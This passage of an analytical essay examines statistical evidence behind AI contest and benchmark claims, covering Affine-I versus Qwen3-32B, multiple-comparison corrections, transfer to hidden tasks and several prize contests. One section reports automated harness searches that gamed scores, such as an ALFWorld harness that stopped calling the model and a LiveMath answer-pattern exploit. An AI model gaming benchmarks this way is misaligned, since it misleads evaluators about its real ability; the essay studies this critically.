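apart, where q is a constant that grows with the number of entries. For four entries on eight benchmarks, q is 2.57 and the required gap is 1.7 places, on a scale where first and last are only three places apart. Eight benchmarks are rarely enough to put close competitors in order.

### Recovering the counts

Some of the missing detail can be worked out from the percentages, assuming one run per task. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so 5.62% corresponds to 5 solved tasks and 3.37% to 3. HumanEval has 164 tasks, and solving 135 and 134 of them gives exactly the two published scores.

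Affine-I leads by two tasks on one of these benchmarks and by one task on the other. Neither lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a lead of at least six tasks because even a 5–0 split is too likely by chance.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the most favourable possibility is that Affine-I solved the same three tasks as Qwen3-32B and two more. Two equally capable models would show a split at least that large half the time. If the two models solved entirely different tasks, the split is 5–3, and equally capable models would show one at least that large 73% of the time. The HumanEval result that TAO Daily describes as "a consistent lead" is a difference of one problem. If either model's result on that problem had been different, the two would have tied on HumanEval, leaving five wins out of seven. An equally capable system would win at least five of seven 23% of the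 time.

It is harder to tell how many tasks the SWE-rebench score is based on, because the benchmark adds new ones every month. Of all task counts up to 300, only multiples of 19 can give 5.26%, starting with 1 of 19, 2 of 38 and 3 of 57. A score of 3 of 57 is quite likely, because the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard lists 57 problems for February 2026. Neither model has a score on the leaderboard for that month, so someone other than SWE-rebench must have run them.

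If the count was 3 of 57, Affine-I beat Qwen3-32B 3–0 on the tasks where their results differed. Two equally capable systems would produce a 3–0 split, in one direction or the other, 25% of the time. If the count was 2 of 38, they would produce a 2–0 split 50% of the time. If it was 1 of 19, the result is no evidence that Affine-I is better, because a single differing task always produces a 1–0 split. TAO Daily calls this benchmark result "the number that matters most".

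Repeated runs could strengthen the result. SWE-rebench normally runs each model five times, and 15 passes in 285 attempts is also 5.26%. Fifteen passes spread over a dozen tasks would be much better evidence than three lucky passes, but nobody can tell which happened without the counts. A larger test was also possible. The benchmark had 294 tasks in 2025, and *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 by June 2026. The same percentage gain on 860 tasks would be a lead of about 45 tasks.

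### The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual

The eight-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 2.34% to 10.34%, is the best evidence in the set, though the two scores are not quite consistent. SWE-bench lists 300 tasks for this benchmark. With one run per task, a score of 10.34% requires a task count that is a multiple of 29, and 2.34% requires 128, 171, 214, 256 or 299 tasks, so no count up to 300 gives both scores.

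Either the two models were scored on different numbers of tasks, or someone made a small error. If both were scored on 300 tasks, 31 and 7 passes would give 10.33% and 2.33%, each 0.01 percentage points below the published score. Passing 30 of 290 tasks and 7 of 299 would match the published scores exactly, which could happen if someone dropped crashed runs from each model's total separately.

The gain is unlikely to be chance in either case. Affine-I passed 31 tasks and Qwen3-32B passed 7, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 12 percentage points even without pairing the results by task. A paired test counts only the tasks that exactly one model passed, and its result is weakest if the models passed no tasks in common, which makes the split 31 to 7. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about once in 9,000 tests. Affine-I is therefore very probably better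 than Qwen3-32B at passing these tasks in whatever harness the testers used.

Much smaller samples also fit the percentages. If Affine-I passed 3 of 29 tasks and Qwen3-32B passed 3 of 128, the gain would not be statistically significant. But those would be odd sample sizes to choose, and a sample near full size is more plausible.

The remaining two leads can't be tested because TAO Daily doesn't give the number of tasks for Tau2-Bench or BrowseComp+. A lead of at least six tasks would require about 180 tasks on Tau2-Bench and 450 on BrowseComp+, and a typical pattern of disagreements would require many more.

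### A baseline of zero

A score of 0.00% can mean that a model can't do the work, or that something prevented it from attempting the work. Agents must write their commands in the format the harness requires, so a model that keeps getting the format wrong fails every task, even if it could otherwise fix the bugs.

Badertdinov and colleagues saw this in another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It often made up the output of its own commands or got stuck in a loop of formatting errors, and finished without a real attempt at a fix. Although it is good at writing code, it scored only 3% to 5%.

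They also tested Qwen3-32B itself. It solved between 11.2% and 13.7% of SWE-rebench tasks from early 2025, depending on the month and whether it used its reasoning mode. If it did equally well on the tasks used for Affine-I, it would have about a 0.1% chance of failing all 57. With only 19 tasks, the chance would be about 10%.

The newer tasks may be harder. But SWE-rebench also removed worked demonstrations from its prompts in February 2026, on the grounds that modern models follow tool formats well without them. Qwen3-32B dates from April 2025 and may have needed them. If the testers used similar prompts, Qwen3-32B's zero could be largely due to formatting errors, and training that taught Affine-I the right format would raise its score without making it better at finding bugs. Affine-I scored 5.26%, less than half of what Qwen3-32B scored on the older tasks.

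Learning the format is useful to anyone who uses that harness, but it does not support TAO Daily's conclusion that the contest created software engineering ability "that did not exist in the base model". To tell the two explanations apart, the testers could count how many of each model's runs ended with a usable fix, whether or not it was correct. They could also give Qwen3-32B a few demonstrations and test it again.

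Other groups' published scores for the unmodified Qwen3-32B on Terminal-Bench 2 show how much the setup can matter. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports 3.37% with the Terminus 2 harness, the same as TAO Daily's baseline. *NexForge* (2026) reports an average of 5.6% over four runs with a different harness, the same as Affine-I's score. These were separate experiments, and run noise could account for some of the difference. Still, the gain attributed to a week of competition is no larger than the gap between these two scores for the starting model.

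The match at 3.37% could be a coincidence, because 3 of 89 is an ordinary result for a weak model. Alternatively, someone may have copied the baseline from the paper and run only Affine-I. An organiser should run both entries in the same harness, but readers cannot check whether that happened here.

Other work has produced much larger gains on this benchmark. *NexForge* trained Qwen3-32B on synthetic terminal tasks and raised its average from 5.6% to 32.3%, or about 24 more of the 89 tasks. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports a rise from 3.4% to 24.3%, and *Terminal-Universe* (2026) lists seven models trained from Qwen3-32B that scored between 24% and 33%. All of these groups trained specifically for terminal work, so their results are not a fair standard for what an open contest should achieve in a week. But they show that 89 tasks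 are enough to detect a large improvement.

### Correcting for eight tests

Testing eight benchmarks separately creates eight chances for a false positive. If two systems are equal and each test has a 5% false positive rate, at least one benchmark will show a "significant" difference 34% of the time. At least one will show a significant difference in favour of the new entry 18% of the time.

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the eight leads has to exceed 2.73 standard errors. The slightly less strict Holm correction first tests the result least likely to be chance, at 5%/8, then the next at 5%/7, and so on until a result fails.

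SWE-bench Multilingual passes the first step easily if the sample was near full size. SWE-rebench, Terminal-Bench 2 and HumanEval fail at every step. An accurate summary would be one clear gain, three results too small to interpret, and four with too little information to test.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. The correction is needed for a claim that an entry is better on at least one benchmark, but not for a claim that it is better on every benchmark, because the entry must then pass a separate test on each one. Good entries will often fail this standard, though. If each test independently detects a real gain 80% of the time, an entry that is better on all eight benchmarks will pass all eight tests only 17% of the time.

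### One estimate for all the benchmarks

Pooling the tasks from several benchmarks gives a single measure of how much better a new entry is, but large benchmarks dominate the result. If the samples were 300 tasks for SWE-bench Multilingual and 57 for SWE-rebench, then Affine-I passed 174 of 610 tasks on the four benchmarks with recoverable counts, and Qwen3-32B passed 144. That is a gain of almost five percentage points, but it mostly reflects one benchmark, because 24 of the 30 extra passes come from SWE-bench Multilingual.

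Averaging the gains gives each benchmark equal weight. If the claim covers only these eight benchmarks, the uncertainty in the average comes only from the tasks and runs. For a claim about this kind of work in general, the choice of benchmarks adds uncertainty, because true gains vary from one benchmark to another.

Statisticians handle this with a random-effects model. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gains across benchmarks and s the standard error of the measured gain on each. The standard error of the average over B benchmarks is

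√((τ² + s²)/B).

More tasks reduce s but leave τ as it was, so the standard error can never fall below τ/√B. The table shows the standard error in points when true gains vary by four points and two entries differ on 20% of tasks:

| Tasks in each benchmark | 4 benchmarks | 8 benchmarks | 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
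| No limit | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Sixteen benchmarks of 100 tasks each give slightly more certainty than eight benchmarks of 500 tasks each, with less than half as many tasks in total. Adding benchmarks can help more than adding tasks to each benchmark, just as adding tasks can help more than adding runs of each task.

Gains can vary widely even within one benchmark. After the training in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose by 27 points on software engineering tasks, 45 on data processing and 60 on data querying. Most of these categories contain only a few tasks, so some of that variation is noise.

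The easiest 95% interval for the average gain treats the gains themselves as the data. It extends on either side of their average by their standard deviation divided by √B, where B is the number of benchmarks, times a value from Student's t distribution (2.36 for eight benchmarks, 3.18 for four). The spread between the measured gains already includes the noise from tasks and runs.

The six published Affine-I gains average 3.5 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 6.4, which seems to rule out zero. If Affine-I lost just one point on each of the other two benchmarks, the average over all eight would fall to 2.4 and the interval would include zero (−0.3 to 5.0). With losses of three points each, the average would be 1.9, with an interval of −1.3 to 5.0. The apparent certainty could therefore come from leaving out two losses, even small ones.

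### Benchmarks that move together

All of these methods assume that each benchmark supplies separate evidence, which is false when benchmarks share a harness, an answer format or a source of tasks. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harness-Bench* that an agent's performance depends on how the harness manages its context, tools, permissions and recovery from errors. If a new entry handles one of those better, it may gain on every benchmark run in the same harness, and the methods would then count one improvement several times.

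Five of Affine-I's six wins are on benchmarks where the model works as an agent over many steps. The sixth is on HumanEval, where each problem requires a single Python function, and Affine-I led by one problem. It lost on BBH, which consists of ordinary questions and answers. These results are consistent with training that mainly made the model better at operating tools, whether through real skill or just better formatting. But Affine-I also lost on MCP Agent Bench, which tests tool use, so the pattern is only suggestive.

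SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Multilingual overlap further, because both take their tasks from bug fixes on GitHub and grade them with each project's own tests. A model that has learned how such tests usually work could gain on both.

Wins on several benchmarks at once are much less surprising when the results share a cause. Suppose half of the variation in each benchmark's result comes from something common to all eight, such as a formatting fault in the older model, and the rest is independent. If the two models are otherwise equal, the newer one is equally likely to win any number of benchmarks from zero to eight. Its chance of winning six or more is 33%, compared with 14.5% if the results were fully independent, and its chance of winning all eight is one in nine instead of one in 256.

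Correlated errors also make the average gain less precise, because the design effect applies to related benchmarks as it does to tasks from the same source. If the errors in the gains have a correlation of 0.3, eight benchmarks count as about 2.6 independent ones. Choosing benchmarks with different harnesses, formats and sources would be better than adding more of the same kind. Where that is impossible, the organiser can average each group of related benchmarks first and count the group as one benchmark.

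### Choosing benchmarks after the results

An organiser who chooses which benchmarks to report after seeing the results can show gains on most of them without a better entry. Suppose two equally good systems are tested on twelve benchmarks, and the organiser publishes eight, keeping as many of one system's wins as possible. That system will win at least six of the eight 61% of the time. With ten benchmarks to choose from, the figure is 38%.

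The choice of benchmarks can also decide which model wins, even when nobody is trying to mislead. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked 55 language models by their average score on every possible set of four of the eight parts of SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first, and the order of the top three was different in almost every case. Many of the models were variants of similar designs, so some of these changes probably reflect near ties, and a much better model would have been harder to displace.

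Dehghani and colleagues found that researchers have more room to pick tests that suit their method in fields without a standard set of benchmarks, such as recommender systems. Agent evaluation is in a similar position. TAO Daily also describes a comparison of three earlier Affine models with Qwen3-32B, dated 7 April 2026. It included BrowseComp-ZH, a set of web research questions in Chinese, and MemoryAgentBench, a test of memory over long contexts. Neither benchmark appears in the Affine-I comparison. There may be good reasons for the change, but no published list fixed the benchmarks in advance, so a reader can't rule out selective reporting.

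### A minimum standard

A claim that covers several benchmarks should come with at least the following:

1. **Benchmarks named beforehand.** The organiser publishes the list before running the entries, with the version of each benchmark, the harness and the rule for excluding failed runs. If a benchmark is too unreliable to count as a loss, it is too unreliable to count as a win.
2. **Counts.** For each entry, the report gives the number of tasks attempted, passed and abandoned because of an error. "3 of 57 against 0 of 57" would have told readers more than "5.26% versus 0.00%".
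3. **Runs.** The same people run both entries in the same harness, the same number of times, and publish every run. They don't copy the baseline from another paper.
4. **Paired intervals.** Each gain has an interval calculated task by task, and any claim about a single benchmark allows for the number tested. A minimum worthwhile gain is also sensible. Affine itself had one by August 2026: besides its margin of three standard errors, it required a lead of more than 0.02 on its own scoring scale, according to the *Affine SN120 mining harness*.
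5. **One pooled estimate.** The organiser chooses the method in advance and gives an interval that reflects the differences between benchmarks. It should also show how the estimate changes when the benchmark with the largest gain is left out.
6. **All losses.** They appear in the same table as the wins, in the same detail, and go into the pooled estimate.

Reports of small gains can come close to this standard. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports that training raised a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on a related benchmark. The researchers used the same harness for both benchmarks, ran every task three times, built no training tasks from either benchmark, and showed the original model's score with its reasoning mode on and off. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the percentages correspond to 7 and 13 passes in 267 attempts.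 Six extra passes are weak evidence, but the paper gives readers enough information to work that out.

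## Whether gains carry over to hidden and different tasks

A new entry that beats the incumbent in a fair test, with enough tasks and a sound grader, is better at something. Calling it "more capable" can still mean any of three things:

- It does better on hidden tasks of the same kind, such as new bug reports from Python projects.
- It does better on other kinds of task, such as writing new features or working in another programming language.
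- People get more out of it in actual use, for example because the maintainers of a project accept more of its patches.

The true score covers only tasks of the same kind. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Contest reports often treat support for the narrowest claim as support for the broadest, without testing anything in between.

The share of a gain that carries over is

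R = (gain on the new tasks) / (gain on the contest tasks),

where both gains compare the same two entries. If the challenger leads by 10 points in the contest and by 6 on the new tasks, R is 60%. The estimate is often very rough. With 100 new tasks, and entries that differ on 20% of them, the 95% interval for the six-point gain runs from about −3 to 15 points. Anything from none of the contest gain to all of it could have carried over.

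### Better models and better harnesses

The three claims apply to whatever the entrant improved, which may be only the harness. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, allows a clean comparison of a model with and without a harness. It gave ten unpublished-style problems to several systems, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026).

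The two extra problems solved out of ten could easily be due to chance. If they are not, the harness improved the system without changing the model inside it, at about 52 times the cost. A mathematician who needs the proofs may find that worth paying.

A gain on a narrow task is still real if the system completes more of that task on new cases, at a price somebody would pay. The smaller quantum circuit from ECDSA.Fail is useful even though it performs only one task. Likewise, a shop that needs an agent for its own catalogue loses nothing if the agent can't repair software.

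### Contests scored again on hidden tasks

The 120 Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues examined suggest that gains carry over to hidden tasks of the same kind, but most of those contests predate AI agents. An industrial maintenance contest held in late 2025 gives a direct comparison for agents. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes how entrants built agents to diagnose faults and plan repairs in equipment such as chillers. Every entry had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B, so entrants competed only on their harnesses.

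Entrants in the planning track changed the model's planning prompts, while those in the execution track changed the code that carried out a fixed plan. The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios during the contest, then rescored each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios involving other classes of equipment.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams rescored | 20 | 13 |
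| Average public score | 54.03% | 54.55% |
| Average hidden score | 42.73% | 53.15% |
| Correlation between public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Planning scores were 11 points lower on average on the hidden scenarios, but teams that did well on the public scenarios still tended to do well. Execution scores hardly changed on average, but the ranking shifted. The team that led on the public scenarios fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

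Patel and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance, but 13 teams and 11 scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. Each scenario is worth 9.1 points, so the leader lost three scenarios and the two climbers gained two each. The 95% interval for the correlation between public and hidden scores runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. If the entries' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck specific to each entry had a standard deviation of 10, the expected correlation would be only 5²/(5² + 10²) = 0.2 even without any tuning.

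The drop in planning scores is also hard to attribute to any one cause. Rescoring each team's best public submission introduces a selection effect, and the new equipment may have been harder to plan for. Tuning probably played some part, because the planning entries became far more elaborate without improving their public scores. An entry whose code matched the organisers' starting template scored 72.7% in public and 54.5% on the hidden scenarios. Another, with a prompt about 12 times as long, got the same public score and 63.6% on the hidden scenarios, a difference of one scenario.

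The final ranking gave the public score a weight of 60% and the hidden score 30%, so a team that had tuned to the public scenarios kept most of the benefit. The remaining 10% was meant for a measure of how well answers matched in meaning, but it counted for almost nothing because the organisers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams.

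The K Prize, a contest for open coding models, went further by collecting its test after the entries were in. Its founder, Andy Konwinski, who also co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, has promised $1 million to the first entry to score above 90%. The first round drew 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Entries closed on 12 March 2025, and the organisers built the test from bug reports that appeared on GitHub after that date, so no model could have been tuned to the test or have memorised its answers.

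Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the K Prize winner solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. News coverage compared this with the 75% that leading systems were then scoring on SWE-bench Verified. The gap does not establish that nine tenths of the SWE-bench score was false, because the two results differ in several ways. According to aggregoctt's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, K Prize entries ran offline with limited computing power, which favoured small open models. The systems scoring 75% had no such limits. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* notes that Konwinski was unsure whether leaked answers or harder problems explained the gap. To find out, someone would have to run the K Prize winner on SWE-bench Verified, or a leading SWE-bench system on the K Prize problems.

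The ARC Prize, a competition on visual puzzles, once produced about 10,000 scores from the same 100 hidden tasks. Its 2025 round instead used 120 hidden tasks for the running leaderboard and a second set of 120 to decide the prizes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team. The best entry scored 24% on the second set, at a cost of 20 cents a task.

ARC Prize lists the next two teams at 16.5% and 12.6%. With 120 tasks, the winner's score of 24% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It is still a much better estimate of the entry's true score than a leaderboard result would be, because nobody had used those tasks to choose or improve entries during the contest. Nobody won the grand prize.

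The 2026 round uses games in which the player has to work out the goal. ARC Prize reports that the round's first mid-year prize went to an entry in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python code.

Scores for the latest AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, a Kaggle contest for open models on competition mathematics, are less informative. The leader had 38 of 50 on 1 December 2025, according to the forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025). Wizwand's *AIMO*, a page of results collected from elsewhere, lists the eventual winner at 46. The two scores are from different dates and perhaps different entries, so the higher final score doesn't show that the hidden problems were easier or that nobody tuned their models to the public ones.

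| Contest | Score to compare | Hidden or final score | Same entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, planning | 54.03% | 42.73% | Yes |
| AssetOpsBench, execution | 54.55% | 53.15% | Yes |
| K Prize, round one | 75%, on SWE-bench Verified | 7.5% | No |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad, round three | 38 of 50, in December 2025 | 46, unconfirmed | Unknown |
| ARC Prize 2025 | Not listed with the prizes | 24% | – |

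Only AssetOpsBench gives both public and hidden scores for the same entries, and its test sets were tiny. A sponsor that wants its results to count as evidence should publish both scores for every finalist and for the entry that led at the start.

### Deepfake detectors on later fakes

A hidden test set soon goes out of date when the thing to be recognised keeps changing. On Bittensor's Subnet 34, some miners produce fake images and videos while others submit programs to detect them. The company BitMind scores the detectors on public benchmarks, a private test set and newly made fakes, and the best detector takes the whole reward for its round. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) does not separate the public and private scores, but it reports a more useful test on fakes made after training had ended.

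BitMind's detectors were frozen on 15 April 2026 and tested on fakes that miners made more than two months later. The image detector caught 92.3% of 16,068 images, and the video detector caught 80.0% of 17,039 videos. Neither rate fell much over the three weeks of the test. However, the collection contained no genuine media, so a detector that labelled everything fake would have scored 100%.

Another test included genuine videos among 814 clips that had circulated on social media in 2024. The detector correctly passed 86.2% of the real clips but caught only 58.2% of the fakes. When its threshold was set to flag no more than 1% of real clips, it caught 24% of the fakes. This last figure is more relevant to a website that needs to avoid accusing many honest users.

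Miyachi and Uys also ran successive versions of the detector on one fixed test, which is the right way to measure progress. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for videos. The later versions had trained on other output from some of the same fake-generating models, so the rise shows the system catching up with new generators but doesn't show that it is better at detecting generators it hasn't trained on.

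Both authors work for BitMind, which extends and retrains the winning entries before using them. The contest supplied designs and data, but the results are for BitMind's finished product, and an unmodified winning entry might do worse.

### Which automatic harness gains survive

A person who improves a harness usually has some idea why a change should help, but an AI agent that rewrites the harness hundreds of times may keep whatever raises the score. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied what such searches find. In each search, a model proposed changes to the harness, a model attempted the tasks with it, and the program kept the harness with the best score on a fixed search set. Most searches used different models to propose changes and attempt tasks, but some used the same model for both.

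They then built two extra versions for comparison. One was the original harness with as much computing as the new one used, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. The other was the new harness with any detected shortcuts switched off. If S is the score on the search set, the gain splits into

T = S(original with more computing) − S(original),

O = S(new) − S(new without shortcuts),

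G = S(new without shortcuts) − S(original with more computing).

T is the part of the gain that extra computing alone could have produced, O is the part from detected overfitting, and G is the rest. Suppose the original harness scores 40%, or 45% with more computing, and the new one scores 60%, or 50% without its shortcuts. The 20-point gain then consists of 5 points from computing (T), 10 from shortcuts (O) and 5 left over (G).

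Ding and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 produced a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of these gains and extra computing for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on lasting improvement, because the auditing agent and the people who checked its work may have missed some shortcuts.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

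- On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, all five harnesses from one search method reached 100% on the search set. One grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and stopped calling the language model at all. It used a fixed list of where objects are usually found and what to do with them.
- On LiveMath, a multiple-choice test, 21 of the 35 search questions offered an answer that amounted to "another option is right, but one can prove more". It was correct every time. All three search methods found this pattern.
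- On CREATE, which rewards varied and imaginative answers, much of the gain came from asking the model more often.
- On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain remained after removing detected shortcuts and allowing for extra computing.

Running the new harness on held-out tasks tests whether its gains carry over. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8. In 4 cases, the new harness did worse than the original.

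Two of those four were SWE-bench harnesses, and the analysis had explained none of their gain by shortcuts or computing. The remainder G is therefore a poor guide to transfer. One of the two had gained 8.3 points, equal to four extra passes on 48 tasks. An exact paired test needs a lead of at least six tasks to reach significance, so that gain may have been luck, even though it was significant in the study's own test.

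Held-out tasks can also overstate transfer when they share an exploitable pattern with the development tasks. The LiveMath pattern appeared in every part of the benchmark. One harness built around it scored 60% on held-out questions, which would have looked like successful transfer, but it answered all 53 questions with the telltale option correctly and only 22 of the other 71.

Whether the ALFWorld program is overfitted depends on the goal. It solves new games of the same kind almost perfectly, which would be a real gain if people needed ALFWorld games solved. But the games exist to test whether a language model can plan, and the program never uses the model, so its score is not evidence of that ability. The program would probably also fail if someone reworded the instructions, since it matches fixed phrases. Changing the tasks slightly without changing the skill they require is therefore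 a better test than adding more tasks from the same generator.

A common precaution is to pick the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks. This raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath, but lowered the score in 6 of 16 cases. Ding and colleagues gave the searching agent the total validation score after each attempt, so the agent could tune the harness somewhat to the validation tasks.

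### Ridges and the change of tasks

Ridges, a Bittensor contest for coding agents, has the best-known claim of fast progress in this field. Its reported SWE-bench scores rose from 54.4% to more than 80% within a few months in 2025. If both figures cover the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the later agent passed at least 128 more tasks, far more than selecting a lucky winner could produce.

Several explanations remain. The harnesses may have improved, or the gains may have come from the stronger models released throughout the year. Entrants could also study the public tasks, whose official fixes were online. Scores above 80% on this benchmark can't be taken at face value either, because some of its tests reject correct work and others accept wrong work.

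Another claim was that Ridges agents had together solved all 50 of 50 selected problems. Combined scores like this rise quickly with the number of agents. If each agent had only a 10% chance of solving each problem, 41 independent agents would have about an even chance of solving all 50 between them. Real agents resemble one another, which increases the number needed, but they also solve far more than 10% of problems, which reduces it. Choosing the problems after seeing which ones the agents had solved would make the score even easier to reach.

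Scores reportedly fell when the organisers changed the tasks. The new tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were, and a lower score does not cancel the earlier progress. A better test is whether the later agents kept their lead. An organiser could check this by running two agents on the new tasks, the one that scored 54.4% and the one that scored above 80%, first as submitted and then with the same model. The runs with a shared model would show how much of the improvement came from the harness.

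### Affine's reward for predictable actions

In Affine's later contest, the link between the score and the skill is less direct. An entry scores higher on recorded turns when the thoughts it writes make a second model's actions more predictable. Suppose an entry's thought raises the probability of the second model's next command from 20% to 40%. That doubling is a gain of one bit of information, because log₂(0.40/0.20) = 1.

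There is a reasonable case for such a rule. An entry needs to follow the problem to predict what a strong agent will do next, and training a small model to imitate a larger one often improves it. Scoring recorded steps also takes much less compute than letting an agent work on a bug for an hour, and it gives a result for every step instead of one pass or fail at the end.

But a predictable action can be wrong. If the second model is about to search the wrong file, a thought that announces the search makes that command more likely but doesn't help fix the bug. An entry can also score higher by stating the next command outright or by learning how the second model tends to phrase things. And because the steps come from recordings, an entry's mistakes don't affect later steps, whereas an early mistake by an agent doing real work can ruin everything that follows.

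In the *Affine SN120 mining harness*, an entrant rightly warns against reading the score as coding ability. Under this rule, a challenger's lead shows that its thoughts predict actions better, but does not show whether it fixes more bugs. The organiser could measure that by having the champion and the challenger work on fresh bugs from start to finish in the same harness. The benchmark comparison for Affine-I did use whole tasks, but it produced only one clear gain.

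### A small model trained on contest records

The best favourable evidence from these networks comes from ORO, the shopping contest that had to counter stored answers. In *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on records of the contest's agents. The model solved 42.7% of held-out shopping problems after training, compared with 18.0% before.

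The same shopping request can reappear with different wording or another shop's name, so such variants were grouped, and each group was kept entirely in the training set or entirely in the held-out test set. A random split would have put near-copies of training problems in the test set.

Two of the three authors work for ORO, which runs the contest. Other researchers measured the published 18.0% with a different harness, which gave the model four tools, while ORO's gave it seven. Bansal and colleagues warn about this difference but report no score for the untrained model in their own harness, which is a serious gap. That run would cost little and would show how much of the 24.7 points came from the training.

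The 42.7% score comes from solving 32 of 75 problems, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 54%. When the researchers sampled eight attempts per problem on the same set, the average success rate was 34.8%. On another set of 90 problems, the model scored 35.6%. The researchers also chose this version of the model after trying several on the same 75 problems, which probably inflated the 42.7% somewhat. A true score in the middle thirties seems more likely, which is still nearly twice the published baseline.

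Not all of the training data came from the contest either. The later stages added about 210 successful runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores of the successive versions help to separate the two sources:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | 75 problems | 90 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, untrained | 18.0% | – |
| After contest records and its own successful attempts | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| After adding Claude's runs | 34.7% | 33.3% |
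| Final version | 42.7% | 35.6% |

Most of the apparent gain came before Claude's runs were added, so the contest records were probably useful. But they were not clearly better than artificial records. Other researchers had trained the same model on records written by a large model and reached 43.6%, again with the four-tool harness.

The winning contest agents show the difference between a harness and a model. The one that Bansal and colleagues examined closely was about 1,850 lines of ordinary Python. Its code determined what to search for and when, and called a language model only to classify the request, compare products and write an explanation. Such agents scored higher than those in which the model controlled these steps. One top entry, which combined several models, scored 77.3% on the 75 problems.

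That result is fine for a customer who wants the right waist bag at the right price. But it made most of the contest's records useless for training a model to act by itself, and the researchers had to discard them. The contest had improved shopping agents without improving any model, and producing a better model took a separate project that used part of the contest's output for training.

These results all come from one fixed catalogue of products and one family of requests. Nobody tested whether the trained model had become better at shopping on live websites, booking travel or repairing code. The evidence supports a gain of uncertain size on hidden tasks of the same kind.

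### Whether the work is good enough to use

The people who maintain a project want a fix to do more than pass the tests. They also want it to fit the rest of the code, avoid breaking anything the tests miss, and be understandable to someone else later.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches by several generations of AI agents without relying on the automatic grader. Its 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project), found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The study adjusted for maintainers' inconsistency and for their rejection of some human patches that the projects had accepted.

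This means the SWE-bench pass rate can't be treated as the share of bugs an agent can fix without a maintainer's help, but it doesn't make half of the progress on the benchmark false. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch before a project accepts it. The newest agents in the study also date from 2025, and later ones may write more acceptable code.

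In a contest, the acceptance rate matters most when it differs between entries. If an incumbent passes 50% of tasks and maintainers would accept 56% of those patches, it supplies usable fixes for 28% of the tasks. A challenger that passes 60% but has an acceptance rate of 45% supplies usable fixes for only 27%, even though it scores ten points higher on the leaderboard. An organiser could check for this by asking maintainers to review a random sample of passing patches from both entries, without telling them which entry produced each patch.

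Some contests produce useful work directly. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched real software for security flaws. In the 2025 final, they found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted for scoring and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11 of them. These are better evidence of practical ability than the 77% success rate on planted flaws, because a system can't find them by learning how the organisers hide flaws. The semifinal turned up only one unplanted flaw, but it covered 5 code collections and the final covered 28, so the difference doesn't measure how much the systems improved. There is also no success rate for unplanted flaws, because nobody knows how many the systems missed.

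## How this compares with other cases of gaming a measure

Schools, investment firms and AI developers also reward people or programs for raising a number, and researchers have checked how far many of those gains reflected real improvement. They often describe the problem as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, came later and is less precise.

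### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pressure on a measure M can separate it from the goal G:

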